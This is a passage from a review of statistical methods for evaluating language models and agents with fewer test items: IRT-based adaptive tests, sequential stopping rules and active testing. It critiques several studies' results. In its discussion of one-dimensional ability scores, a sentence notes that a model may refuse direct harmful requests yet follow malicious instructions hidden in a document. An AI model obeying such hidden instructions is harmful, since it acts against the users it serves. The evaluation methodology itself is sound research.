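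Li and colleagues argue that TinyBenchmarks uses an IRT model that fits the data poorly. They measure fit with RMSEA, where values below 0.05 count as good and values above 0.10 as poor. ATLAS gets between 0.044 and 0.069, while TinyBenchmarks gets between 364 and 647. Values that large suggest that the calculation failed, perhaps because TinyBenchmarks estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 models. They are a reason to check the TinyBenchmarks IRT model, but they can't show how much worse it fits than the ATLAS one.

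An evaluator needs the calibration to hold for models that nobody has tested yet. Li and colleagues checked this only on ARC. When they left the 321 models in the Mixtral family out of the calibration and then tested on them, the ability error barely changed, from 0.084 to 0.091, but the score error rose from 3.2 points to 4.4. When they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on 322 later ones, the ability error rose to 0.126 and the score error was again 4.4 points. For models that get between 50% and 80% of ARC items right, the percentage correct on 89 random items would miss the full score by three to four points on average. An evaluator who wants a new model's benchmark score may therefore gain little from using ATLAS instead of a random sample.

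### Fluid Benchmarking separates scoring from selection

An adaptive test differs from a random sample in how it chooses items and how it scores them. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, measured the effects of item choice and scoring separately. They used results from 102 language models to calibrate a 2PL model for each of six benchmarks. They then followed six other models through training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each.

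One measure was the error in using a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar capability, for example using ARC to predict MMLU. The other was how much the results changed from one saved version to the next, relative to the overall improvement, so a steadily rising curve scores about 1. Lower is better for both.

| Items | Rank error: random items, accuracy | Rank error: random items, IRT | Rank error: adaptive items, IRT | Fluctuation: random items, accuracy | Fluctuation: random items, IRT | Fluctuation: adaptive items, IRT |
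|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, IRT scoring accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in rank error, and evaluators can get that part without adaptive selection. Adaptive selection accounts for about 85% of the reduction in fluctuation. It also helps with ranking when the test is very short. Ten adaptive items predicted ranks about as well as 100 random ones scored the same way, but at 500 items adaptive selection had almost no advantage over random selection.

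This is the cleanest evidence for adaptive selection among the studies of IRT, because the item model and the scoring stay the same. It also answers Lovish Madaan and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 of a "false promise of item response theory" because methods such as TinyBenchmarks made results fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues also found that TinyBenchmarks, at 100 items, scored 30.5 for fluctuation, which is worse than random items with plain accuracy. They attribute this to giving every model the same items, which wastes the information about difficulty.

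Adaptive selection also reduced the number of mislabelled questions, from an average of 0.75 in a random set of 100 MMLU questions to 0.01 in an adaptive set. Strong models tend to "fail" a question with a wrong answer key, so calibration gives it a low discrimination and the method rarely selects it. When Hofmann and colleagues ended each test once the standard error was low enough, the number of HellaSwag items a model needed rose from about 20 early in training to more than 80 midway, so any fixed length would have been too long early on or too short midway.

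### A medical exam and six safety benchmarks

Calibration data can come from people instead of other AI models. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a non-public Chinese medical exam in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, with item parameters estimated from more than 40,000 students. They tested 38 language models on all the questions and then adaptively, with a target standard error of 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates had a correlation of 0.988 with those from the full set.

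The lengths of these tests follow the arithmetic above. Mid-level models needed about 23 items because the bank has enough questions that discriminate well near their level. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model, needed 73 and answered 90% of them correctly. Its estimated ability was above 2, but the hardest question in the bank has a difficulty of only 1.44, so the test had no items that matched its level.

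Zheng and colleagues also simulated 3,600 test-takers to see how much adaptation contributes. To reach a standard error of 0.316, adaptive selection needed 58 items and random selection needed 89, so adaptation saved about a third of the items. Nearly all of the reduction from the full 2,815 items comes from accepting a less precise estimate, since a random test of equal precision would already be 96.8% shorter than the full set, compared with 97.9% for the adaptive test.

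The study also reports that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full exam, which is hard to believe at this precision. Several neighbours in the ranking have full-exam abilities within 0.01 of each other, and a test with a standard error of 0.3 should often reverse such pairs. It is also odd that two models with published estimates of −0.24 and −0.34 got 62.5% and 37.5% of their 24 items right, because most items in the bank seem too similar in difficulty to explain such a gap. The perfect ranking and the high correlation both come from these estimates, so they deserve less weight than the simulation.

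Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, with results for 29 to 82 models. Here, "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated on the rest, and checked how well a short test reproduced the ten models' full-benchmark ranking. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items were needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation with the same number of randomly chosen items.

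| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 (3,000 items) |

Adaptive selection clearly helped on three benchmarks, helped a little on WMDP and made no useful difference on HarmBench. It did worse than random selection on SafetyBench, where random selection needed about 556 items to reach 0.90 and adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Its most impressive result was a saving of 99.9% on AIR-Bench, but random selection saved 99.3% there, reaching 0.93 with 38 items.

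A correlation of 0.90 among ten models is also a lenient target. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. That may be good enough for a rough ranking, but not for deciding which of two similar models is safer.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive selection will help most where a few items discriminate much more sharply than the rest. Their own data fit this rule poorly. SafetyBench has one of the most uneven sets of items but gave the worst result for longer tests, while SimpleSafetyTests has the most even set and still showed a clear benefit.

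### Can one number describe a model?

IRT with a single θ assumes that a better model is more likely to answer each item correctly. The agent from the previous section that fetched a key from far away but not from nearby would break this assumption. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that language models can succeed on complex medical questions while lacking basic, safety-critical knowledge. They checked the students' answers and found one dominant ability, but this doesn't show that the models' answers have the same structure.

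How well a single ability score describes a model depends on the subject being tested. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) analysed 6,544 model entries on MMLU in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. A single underlying dimension accounted for 64% of the variation in answers in high school psychology but 26% in abstract algebra, where a second dimension was more than half as strong as the first. Of the 100 algebra questions, 46 had no discrimination, meaning that better models were no more likely to answer them correctly.

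The natural remedy is to give each model several abilities, but this means estimating more values. Hofmann and colleagues tried it and got worse results than with a separate single ability for each benchmark. Both their team and Li's also found evidence that a single ability captures something real. When Li and colleagues ranked models on college chemistry and on high school chemistry, the two rankings correlated at 0.90 using ability and 0.44 using accuracy.

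These results support using θ to rank models within a narrow subject, but not using it to infer that a model can do a particular thing. Two models with the same overall ability may fail on different items, but an adaptive test's score is reconstructed on the assumption that they don't. The problem is worse for safety, because a model may refuse direct requests for harmful help yet follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. Spagliardi and colleagues mention this kind of uneven behavior as a limitation.

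### Calibration needs many earlier models

Before an adaptive test can use fewer items, someone has to run many models on the full benchmark. Ling and colleagues say that some adaptive methods require well-calibrated historical data. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in item parameters falls with the square root of the number of models. Calibrating on 102 models, as Hofmann and colleagues did, should therefore leave errors almost six times as large as calibrating on the 3,467 that Li and colleagues used for HellaSwag.

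Running the same model repeatedly doesn't help much, because it adds no new test-takers. Variants of one base model may not count as fully separate test-takers either, since they tend to share strengths. Takayama and Shimizu found that models derived from Mistral formed a visible group.

Poor calibration especially harms adaptive tests because they select the items with the highest estimated discrimination. When few models are used for calibration, many of those estimates are high only by chance. This may explain the failure on SafetyBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues had 19 models left to calibrate 11,435 items. Random items scored with the same item parameters reached a correlation of 0.97, so the problem was how the adaptive test selected items. But calibrating WMDP with 19 models did less harm, so the number of models can't be the whole explanation.

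Calibration is even harder for agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has results for at most 18 agents per benchmark. An evaluator who had to pay for 102 full runs to calibrate the test, and then saved 90% of the cost of a full run on each adaptive test, would break even only after 114 tests. Public leaderboards can spread that cost over many users. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend IRT for expensive benchmarks that people will reuse often, and running the full benchmark for a one-off evaluation.

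Models that report a probability for each answer option can ease the shortage. Takayama and Shimizu's simulations started with 100 models whose answers were recorded only as right or wrong. Adding 50 models that reported probabilities improved calibration slightly more than adding another 100 that didn't. But many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and models that reason before answering have no simple probability to report. The result also has no obvious equivalent for an agent that spends an hour repairing a program.

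Calibration also goes out of date. If no earlier model solved a set of items, the data can't show which of them is hardest. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones will quickly reach those items, and the method then has no basis for choosing the next one. Hofmann and colleagues therefore advise refitting the item parameters regularly. For frontier models, this means paying for full runs of the newest and most expensive systems, which adaptive testing was supposed to avoid.

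### When the wrong model chooses the questions

If an evaluator scores a fixed test with a bad statistical model, the answers can still be reanalyzed with a better one. An adaptive test also uses the model to choose questions, so a bad model affects which answers the evaluator collects. The choice of IRT model alone can matter a good deal. When Li and colleagues replaced the 3PL model with the 2PL on ARC, the test grew from 89 items to 135, and the score error rose from 3.2 points to 6.8.

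The most direct evidence on this danger comes from a study of people. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) wanted to predict survey respondents' answers to five questions about their values from their answers to some of 86 other questions. The hypotheses were 2,058 personas, each based on a real American. GPT-5-mini estimated how each persona would answer every question, and each of a respondent's answers shifted probability between personas.

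They compared a greedy adaptive rule with a fixed list, both designed to reduce uncertainty about the five targets. They tested both on simulated respondents, who each answered like one of the personas, and on 17,692 real people. The table shows the prediction error (log loss). Lower is better, and treating all four answers as equally likely would give 1.386.

| Questions asked | Simulated people, adaptive | Simulated people, fixed | Real people, adaptive | Real people, fixed |
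|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.089 | 1.104 | 1.019 | 1.039 |
| 10 | 1.068 | 1.094 | 1.006 | 1.020 |
| 15 | 1.055 | 1.080 | 1.001 | 0.991 |
| 20 | 1.043 | 1.074 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 1.011 | 1.029 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| 86 | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

When the hypotheses were right, the adaptive rule predicted better than the fixed list until both had used every question. With real people, the adaptive rule was ahead after five and ten questions, but the fixed list was ahead by 15. The fixed list also predicted better with 20 questions than with all 86, so extra answers can make predictions worse when the model is wrong.

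Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcommitment. No persona exactly matches a real person, and early answers may favour the wrong group of personas. The adaptive rule then selects questions that separate the personas within that group, which do little to reveal the mistake. A fixed list still includes questions about other things because it doesn't depend on the early answers.

This gets worse as the hypotheses make more confident predictions. In one variant, each persona gave its most likely answer with 90% probability, which brings the method close to eliminating hypotheses outright. Prediction error on real people rose with every additional question, even for the fixed list. After 50 questions it reached 1.421, higher than the error from treating all answers as equally likely.

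The study is limited evidence about AI evaluation. Its subjects were people, and it measured predictions of survey answers rather than ability. The differences are small, though much larger than the statistical error. The study also used only one set of five target questions, so the fixed list's lead may be partly luck. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on who answers the questions, and an evaluator can't know beforehand at what length a fixed test would overtake an adaptive one.

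As a precaution, evaluators can add some randomly chosen items to every adaptive test and compare the results with the IRT model's predictions. Thirty random items would reveal a large error in the predictions but not a small one, because the pass rate on 30 items can easily be off by nine percentage points by chance. Checking the model to within three points would take nearly 300 items, several times as many as the adaptive test itself.

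## Stopping a test early when the question is which model is better

Computerized adaptive tests use fewer items by choosing them well. An evaluator can also shorten a test by drawing tasks at random and stopping as soon as the answer is clear. This suits questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether model A or model B is better, or whether an agent meets a pass mark.

### Wald's sequential test

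Suppose a firm will deploy an agent that completes 70% of its tasks but not one that completes 50%, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. If it fixes the number of test tasks beforehand, it needs about 62. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, needs about half as many on average.

The evaluator tracks how much more probable the results so far would be at a 70% success rate than at 50%. This ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each failure by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The evaluator accepts 70% once the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and accepts 50% once it falls to 1/19. Nine successes in a row are enough to accept 70%, and six failures in a row are enough to accept 50%. Mixed results take longer: after 15 successes and 5 failures the ratio is about 12, and two more successes raise it to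 about 24, ending the test at 22 tasks.

The average length is roughly the evidence required divided by the evidence that one task provides, both measured in logarithms. For an agent with a 70% success rate, this is

(0.95 − 0.05) × ln 19 / (0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6) ≈ 32 tasks

The estimated average for a 50% agent is about 30. Actual averages are slightly higher because the last result usually pushes the ratio past the threshold. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) measured an excess of 2% to 14% when it applied the SPRT to responses to a marketing email.

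If the true rate lies between the two hypothesized rates, the test takes longer. At a true rate of 60%, it averages between 50 and 60 tasks, and roughly a third of runs need more than the fixed test's 62 tasks. At 90%, it takes about 12. Stopping early therefore saves the most tasks when one model is clearly better, and evaluators should set a maximum length in case the models are close.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the SPRT to check whether an update has made an agent worse. Suppose the success rate should be 90%, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 80%. With a 5% chance of rejecting an agent still at 90% and a 10% chance of missing the fall, the paper's formulas give an average of about 54 runs at either success rate, compared with about 101 for a test with a fixed number of runs. The paper's example gives an average of 34 for an agent that has got worse, but that figure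 does not follow from the formulas. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

To compare two models, an evaluator can run both on the same tasks and count only the decisive tasks, those that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose the two hypotheses are that model A wins 60% of decisive tasks and that model B wins 60% of them. Each win multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5 in the winner's favour, and the evaluator stops when one model is eight wins ahead. If A does win 60%, this test takes 37 decisive tasks on average and wrongly picks B 4% of the time. A fixed-length test with a 5% chance of error needs about 65 decisive tasks.

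Most tasks may not be decisive, however. If the models get different results on one task in five, 37 decisive tasks require 185 tasks in total, and the 60–40 split is a gap of only four percentage points between the models' overall scores. If the models are equally good, the test takes 320 tasks on average and then picks a winner by chance. To find out that two models are equivalent, an evaluator has to allow that as a third verdict.

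The same test works on text instead of tasks. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses it to estimate how many tokens it takes to tell which of two models predicts language better.

### Why repeated checking needs a correction

Running an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result makes false positives more likely. If two models are equally good and an evaluator checks five times at the 5% level, at equal intervals, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is about 14%, because random variation can produce a significant result at any check. The chance stays below five times 5% because later checks include the earlier data.

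| Number of looks | False alarms without correction | Pocock's significance level for each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |

An evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval, with no limit on the number of checks, will almost certainly see a false alarm eventually. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a leaderboard of poker agents whose evaluators watched such an interval and stopped at the first favourable result. When there was no real difference, 61% of the entries still produced a favourable result.

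Group sequential tests, used in clinical trials, fix this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version uses the same stricter significance level at every look, chosen so that the false-alarm rate over all looks is 5%. The evaluator has to set the maximum number of looks in advance. If the test never stops early, a five-look design needs about 20% more tasks than a single fixed test with the same chance of detecting a difference.

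Checking only after each batch also shortens the wait when testing agents, because the tasks in a batch can run in parallel. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 32 tasks would take about 50 hours one after another, but at most 15 hours in five batches.

An evaluator can safely check Wald's ratio after every task. If the agent's true success rate is 50%, each task is equally likely to multiply the ratio by 1.4 or by 0.6, so the average factor is 1. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, explain the general principle using e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no real effect. In that case, if an evaluator multiplies successive e-values, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often they look. They can also stop without a verdict and resume the test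 later. This flexibility usually pushes the false-positive rate below the stated 5%, so the test may need more data than a design with planned looks.

Confidence sequences do the same for estimates. They are intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain the true value however often the results are checked. Li and colleagues applied two kinds to 71,439 poker hands played by 15 language-model agents, after a statistical correction had removed much of the luck. With an approximate sequence, the correction reduced the number of hands needed for a given precision by a median factor of 74. But this sequence's false-positive rate on the corrected results averaged 12% instead of the intended 5%. A more conservative sequence had almost no false positives, but the correction then reduced the number of hands by only about a quarter.

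### Savings on a leaderboard of vision-language models

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) tried Pocock's method on recorded answers from 206 models that process images and text. The benchmark combined six datasets with about 14,400 examples. Each test began with 100 examples per dataset and continued in batches of 100 until it met a stopping rule.

| Goal | Share of the benchmark used |
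|---|---|
| Estimate one model's score to within 3 points | 15% |
| Estimate it to within 2 points | 30% |
| Estimate it to within 1.5 points | about 50% |
| Rank five of the top 15 models, treating gaps under 2 points as ties | 60% |
| Decide whether a new model beats the old one by at least 2 points | 63% |

As with the medical exam, the savings in the first three rows come from accepting a less precise score. A random sample of the same size, fixed beforehand, would be at least as precise, because it needs no correction for checking the results repeatedly. The main benefit of the sequential method is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess the right sample size.

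Stopping early is more useful for comparisons, because an evaluator doesn't know beforehand how far apart two models are. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When the gap was more than two points, they usually skipped at least 60% of the examples. When it was below 1.2 points, they typically used the whole benchmark and still found no significant difference.

The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. But the sequential test could use up to 14,400 examples, so the higher rate doesn't show that it makes better use of each one. Arviv and colleagues note that the fixed test has more statistical power per example. They did not correct for the number of pairs when they ranked several models.

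### Ranking several models at once

An evaluator who only needs a ranking can stop testing models whose positions are already clear. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, combine this idea with an adaptive test based on item response theory. They extend the test from right-or-wrong answers to continuous scores, such as a rating of a summary's quality between 0 and 1.

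After each answer, the method calculates the probability that one model's ability exceeds another's. To do this, it divides the gap between the two ability estimates by their combined standard error and converts the result to a probability. For estimates of 0.5 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.1, the probability is 98%. Testing stops when this probability passes 97.5% for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, or when the budget runs out. Pairs that remain uncertain count as ties.

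When it is still unclear which of two models is better, testing either one helps, so the method favours the cheaper one. For each model, it divides the squared standard error by the cost per item and by the number of items already given plus one, then tests the model with the highest result. If one model costs a tenth as much as another and their answers are equally noisy, the cheaper model ends up with about three times as many items.

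Balkır and colleagues tested 21 models from six families, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The five datasets covered plain-language summaries of biomedical articles (BioLaySumm), summaries of government reports (GovReport), question answering (TruthfulQA), translation from Turkish to English (FLORES) and detection of personal information (Nemotron-PII). In each trial they calibrated the items on 17 models and ranked the other four. The budget was equivalent to 20 items per model.

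The adaptive method used 2% of the items, and its rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.75 with those from the full datasets, which means it put about seven in eight pairs of models in the right order. The same number of random items reached 0.62, and a fixed list of the most discriminating items reached 0.71. The fixed list and the adaptive method each did best in four of the nine combinations of dataset and metric. On three models from families missing from the calibration data, the fixed list averaged 0.63 and the adaptive method averaged 0.76, although three models give only three pairs to rank.

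Adaptive stopping reduced the number of items by 32% and the cost by 39% compared with a fixed-length adaptive test. But the fixed-length test gave each of the four models as many items as adaptive stopping gave its most-tested model, so it could never use fewer items in total. The stopping rule would have needed roughly 30 to 100 items per model, more than the budget allowed. The saving therefore seems to come mostly from dividing a fixed budget unevenly rather than stopping once the ranking was clear. The fixed-length test ranked the models slightly better, with a correlation of 0.78.

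When the method was confident about a pair, it was right 99% of the time, but it called 51% of pairs ties, while the full data left only 26% unresolved. Balkır and colleagues warn that each comparison has its own chance of error. With five equally good models, the chance of at least one false ranking among the four neighbouring pairs is about 18%. Calibration required the equivalent of 68 full runs per dataset, so the method reduces total testing only after about 70 evaluations.

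A strict guarantee on the whole result can cancel much of the saving. Balsubramani ran algorithms that look for the best of several models with at most a 10% chance of error, and the tests included 11 language models on MMLU. Under a stopping rule with a proven guarantee, two adaptive algorithms needed 9 to 15 times the theoretical minimum. Most of the excess arose because the rule was much more cautious than a 10% error rate requires.

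### What early stopping gives up

A test that stops early may reach the right verdict but give a misleading score. An agent with a true success rate of 75% passes its first nine tasks about 8% of the time. The SPRT in the first example would then correctly accept it as the better kind of agent, but the agent's recorded success rate would be 100%. An evaluator who also needs a score has to keep testing until the estimate is precise enough, using a method that accounts for the stopping rule.

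A partial run may also miss rare kinds of task. If database repairs make up 5% of a benchmark, a random sample of 32 tasks has a 19% chance of containing none. Huang (2026) replayed completed agent benchmarks to measure how much this matters in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* A partial run counted as sufficient if it led to few wrong verdicts, represented each group of tasks roughly in proportion, and left at most a quarter of comparisons unresolved. The table shows the smallest sufficient share of tasks for each size of lead the evaluator wanted to establish.

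| Benchmark | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Lite | over 95% | 55% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Partial runs on a quarter of SWE-bench Verified rarely led to a wrong verdict, but 94% of comparisons ended without one. The strict coverage rule explains some of the high figures. When Huang allowed one fewer task from each software project, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to establish any lead.

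Running the cheapest tasks first made coverage much worse. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for 12% of the cost but never adequately represented all three customer-service domains. It also missed four of the five cases in which one agent led another by more than five points. That test involved only four agents, but the risk is general because cheap tasks may be easier or come from only a few domains.

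One remedy is to run a separate test for each type of task. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) does this for pairs of small language models, using ten groups of questions and limiting the chance of any false alarm across the groups. But each test then needs enough tasks to reach its own result, so stopping early saves fewer tasks overall.

Models that stopped at different points are also hard to compare. If A beat B after 40 tasks and C beat D after 300, the results do not show whether A is better than C. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete record of the tests each model received. Giving every model the tasks in the same random order also helps. An evaluator can then compare A with C on the 40 tasks that both attempted, and run A on more of C's tasks if those are not enough.

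## Choosing test items on which models disagree

The sequential tests described so far mostly draw tasks at random. An evaluator can also favour tasks that are likely to be informative, but for most benchmarks nobody can list the possible descriptions of an agent and work out what each one predicts. The evaluator can use earlier models in place of these descriptions. If 50 earlier models all answered a question correctly, a new model probably will too, so its answer reveals little compared with its answer to a question that half of them got wrong. This is query by committee with real models as the committee. PCML similarly tested where the predictions of its optimistic and pessimistic models differed.

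Evaluators without results from earlier models can use a surrogate, a separate model that predicts the correct answers. They then test the items on which the surrogate and the tested model disagree.

### A fixed set of disputed questions

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) reduces a benchmark to the 100 questions on which earlier models disagree most. It measures disagreement on a question by taking the highest probability that any model gives each answer option and adding these values up. The total is 1 if all the models give identical probabilities, and 3 if some are certain of A, others of B and the rest of C.

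They also try a second measure, which equals the expected information gain about which model is answering. They prove that the question with the highest value on this measure is the most informative about a model's score, but the proof assumes every model has a different score, so that knowing the score is the same as knowing the model. Suppose four earlier models score 50%, 51%, 80% and 81%. A question that separates the weak pair from the strong pair gives one bit of information about which model is answering. A question that separates the first and third models from the second and fourth also gives one bit, but it barely helps to predict a score.

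DISCO gives every model the same 100 questions, which the model can answer all at once. A random forest, a statistical predictor trained on earlier models, then estimates the new model's full score from the probabilities that model gave to the answer options. Rubinstein and colleagues used 424 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They selected the questions and trained the predictor using models published before 13 January 2024, then tested the method on later ones. The table shows the average error in percentage points with 100 questions.

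| Benchmark | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, predictor | Disputed questions, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.45 | 1.81 | 1.07 |
| HellaSwag | 2.85 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| WinoGrande | 3.60 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| ARC | 2.61 | 1.72 | 1.47 |

The predictor accounts for between 69% and 89% of the improvement, and it also works with random questions. For ranking models on MMLU, choosing questions on which models disagree matters more than the predictor. The predictor raises the rank correlation with the full benchmark from 0.916 to 0.933, and adding disputed questions raises it to 0.987. On the other three benchmarks, the predictor accounts for more than half of the improvement in ranking.

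DISCO needs results from many earlier models. Running 385 of them on MMLU took 3,284 GPU hours, and DISCO saves about 8.5 hours per new model, so it takes 389 evaluations to make up for the initial computation. Developers who test hundreds of saved versions during training, or who can download earlier results, will find this acceptable. With only 30 earlier models, however, the rank correlation was 0.844, lower than the correlation from plain accuracy on random questions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has fewer than 30 agents per benchmark. DISCO also needs a probability for each of several fixed answer options, which an agent repairing a program does not provide.

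### Correcting the score for the choice of hard tasks

An agent's success rate on tasks where models disagree can differ from its success rate on the whole benchmark. DISCO therefore trains a predictor to estimate the whole-benchmark score. An evaluator who has no earlier models to train a predictor on can correct the score with weights instead.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks, all of which the agent passes, and 20 hard ones, of which it passes half, so its true score is 90%. An evaluator who tests only ten hard tasks because they are more informative will get a score of about 50%, and testing the other ten hard tasks won't correct it. Testing ten tasks from each group also gives a misleading score unless the results are weighted by group size, since the agent would pass about 15 of the 20, or 75%.

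The evaluator knows how likely each task was to be selected, though. An easy task had a one-in-eight chance, so it should count for eight tasks, while a hard task had a one-in-two chance and should count for two. If the agent passes all ten easy tasks and five of the ten hard ones, those passes count for 80 + 10 = 90 of the 100 tasks, which is the correct score.

In practice the agent might pass four or six of the sampled hard tasks, which would give an estimate of 88% or 92%. The standard error is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for a simple random sample of 20 tasks. The weighted sample is more precise because more of its tasks come from the group where results vary.

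### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, turned this kind of weighting into a general method. They wanted to measure the error of image classifiers when correct labels are expensive, for instance because an expert must provide them. The classifier first answers every item. A surrogate model then estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, and the method draws an item at random, favouring likely errors. After a person labels the item, the evaluator can retrain the surrogate with the new label and draw again.

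The weight of the item drawn at step m is

v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where N is the number of items, M is the number of tests planned and q is the probability with which the method chose that item. If all remaining items are equally likely, the weight is 1. In the example with 100 tasks and 20 tests, suppose the first draw is equally likely to come from either group. A hard task then gets a weight of 0.52 and an easy one 1.48. The average of the weighted results is correct in expectation even if the surrogate is poor, provided that every item has some chance of being drawn. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability for each item, which also keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

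If the surrogate predicted the tested model's loss on every item exactly and the evaluator drew items in proportion to that loss, a single draw would give the exact average. Real surrogates are far less accurate, but they still help. Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on two simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one.

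The surrogate has to be able to disagree with the tested model. Using a neural network as its own surrogate gave worse results than random sampling, because the network was confident about many of its mistakes. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a different kind of model that made different mistakes.

Active testing also treats chance differently from a search for the right description of an agent. A task decided by a coin toss can't help separate hypotheses, but it still affects the agent's score. Kossen and colleagues found that a rule based on information gain, which avoids such tasks, did worse than a rule that favours uncertain ones.

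According to *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), researchers in this field usually assume that labelling is the main cost and ignore the others. For agents, running a task often costs more than labelling the answer. A script can check whether a program works, while the run may cost hundreds of dollars. A method that needs the agent's answer to every task before choosing which ones to label would then save nothing.

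Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduce the computation needed to choose the items. They build the surrogate once, by putting a few labelled examples into a language model's prompt, and don't update it. The surrogate can be much smaller than the tested model, and a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing one with 70 billion. On four text-classification datasets, the typical squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling, which would need about 50% more labels to match it. This is a smaller gain than Kossen and colleagues reported for images.

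The main version still uses the tested model's answers to every item, but because the surrogate is frozen, the labels do not affect which items are selected. In a second version, the evaluator uses only the surrogate's uncertainty and can draw the whole sample before running the tested model. A third version, better suited to agent benchmarks, assumes that the correct answers are already known and favours items that the surrogate gets wrong, which reduces the number of runs rather than labels. It did better than random sampling on three of the four datasets and about as well on the fourth.

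Wrong labels can ruin the selection. When Berrada and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as both the surrogate and the tested model on a set of film reviews, active testing did badly. They found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss had the wrong label. Removing these and other high-loss reviews solved the problem. Active testing tends to select mislabelled questions because it favours unexpected failures, whereas Fluid Benchmarking tends to avoid them. An evaluator who applies active testing to agents should therefore expect to find broken tasks and faulty grading scripts.

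*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), the latest extension, uses a separate black-box model to predict the loss on each item. The labelled items are then used only to measure the errors in these predictions. This makes the estimate more precise when the predictions are good, without biasing it when they are bad. The method needed fewer labels than earlier methods on image classification and on predicting numbers from tables.

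### Finding the best of several models

Someone choosing between existing models doesn't need accurate scores for all of them. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, present a method called CODA for this case. Every candidate has already classified every item, and only the correct labels are missing. CODA then works as follows:

1. Treat the candidates' combined vote on each item as a provisional label, and use it to estimate how often each candidate confuses one category with another.
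2. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the best.
3. For every unlabelled item, calculate how much its label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
4. Ask a person to label the most informative item, update the estimates, and repeat.

CODA adapts to each new label, but like the original form of active testing, it reduces the number of labels needed, not the number of runs. CODA only handles classification, but an evaluator could use a similar method when agents have finished their work and an expert has to judge it.

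Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with about 3,600 models in total. More than half of the time, it found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels. They also added up how far each method's choice fell short of the best model over the first 100 labels. By this measure, CODA was the best of six methods on 18 tasks.

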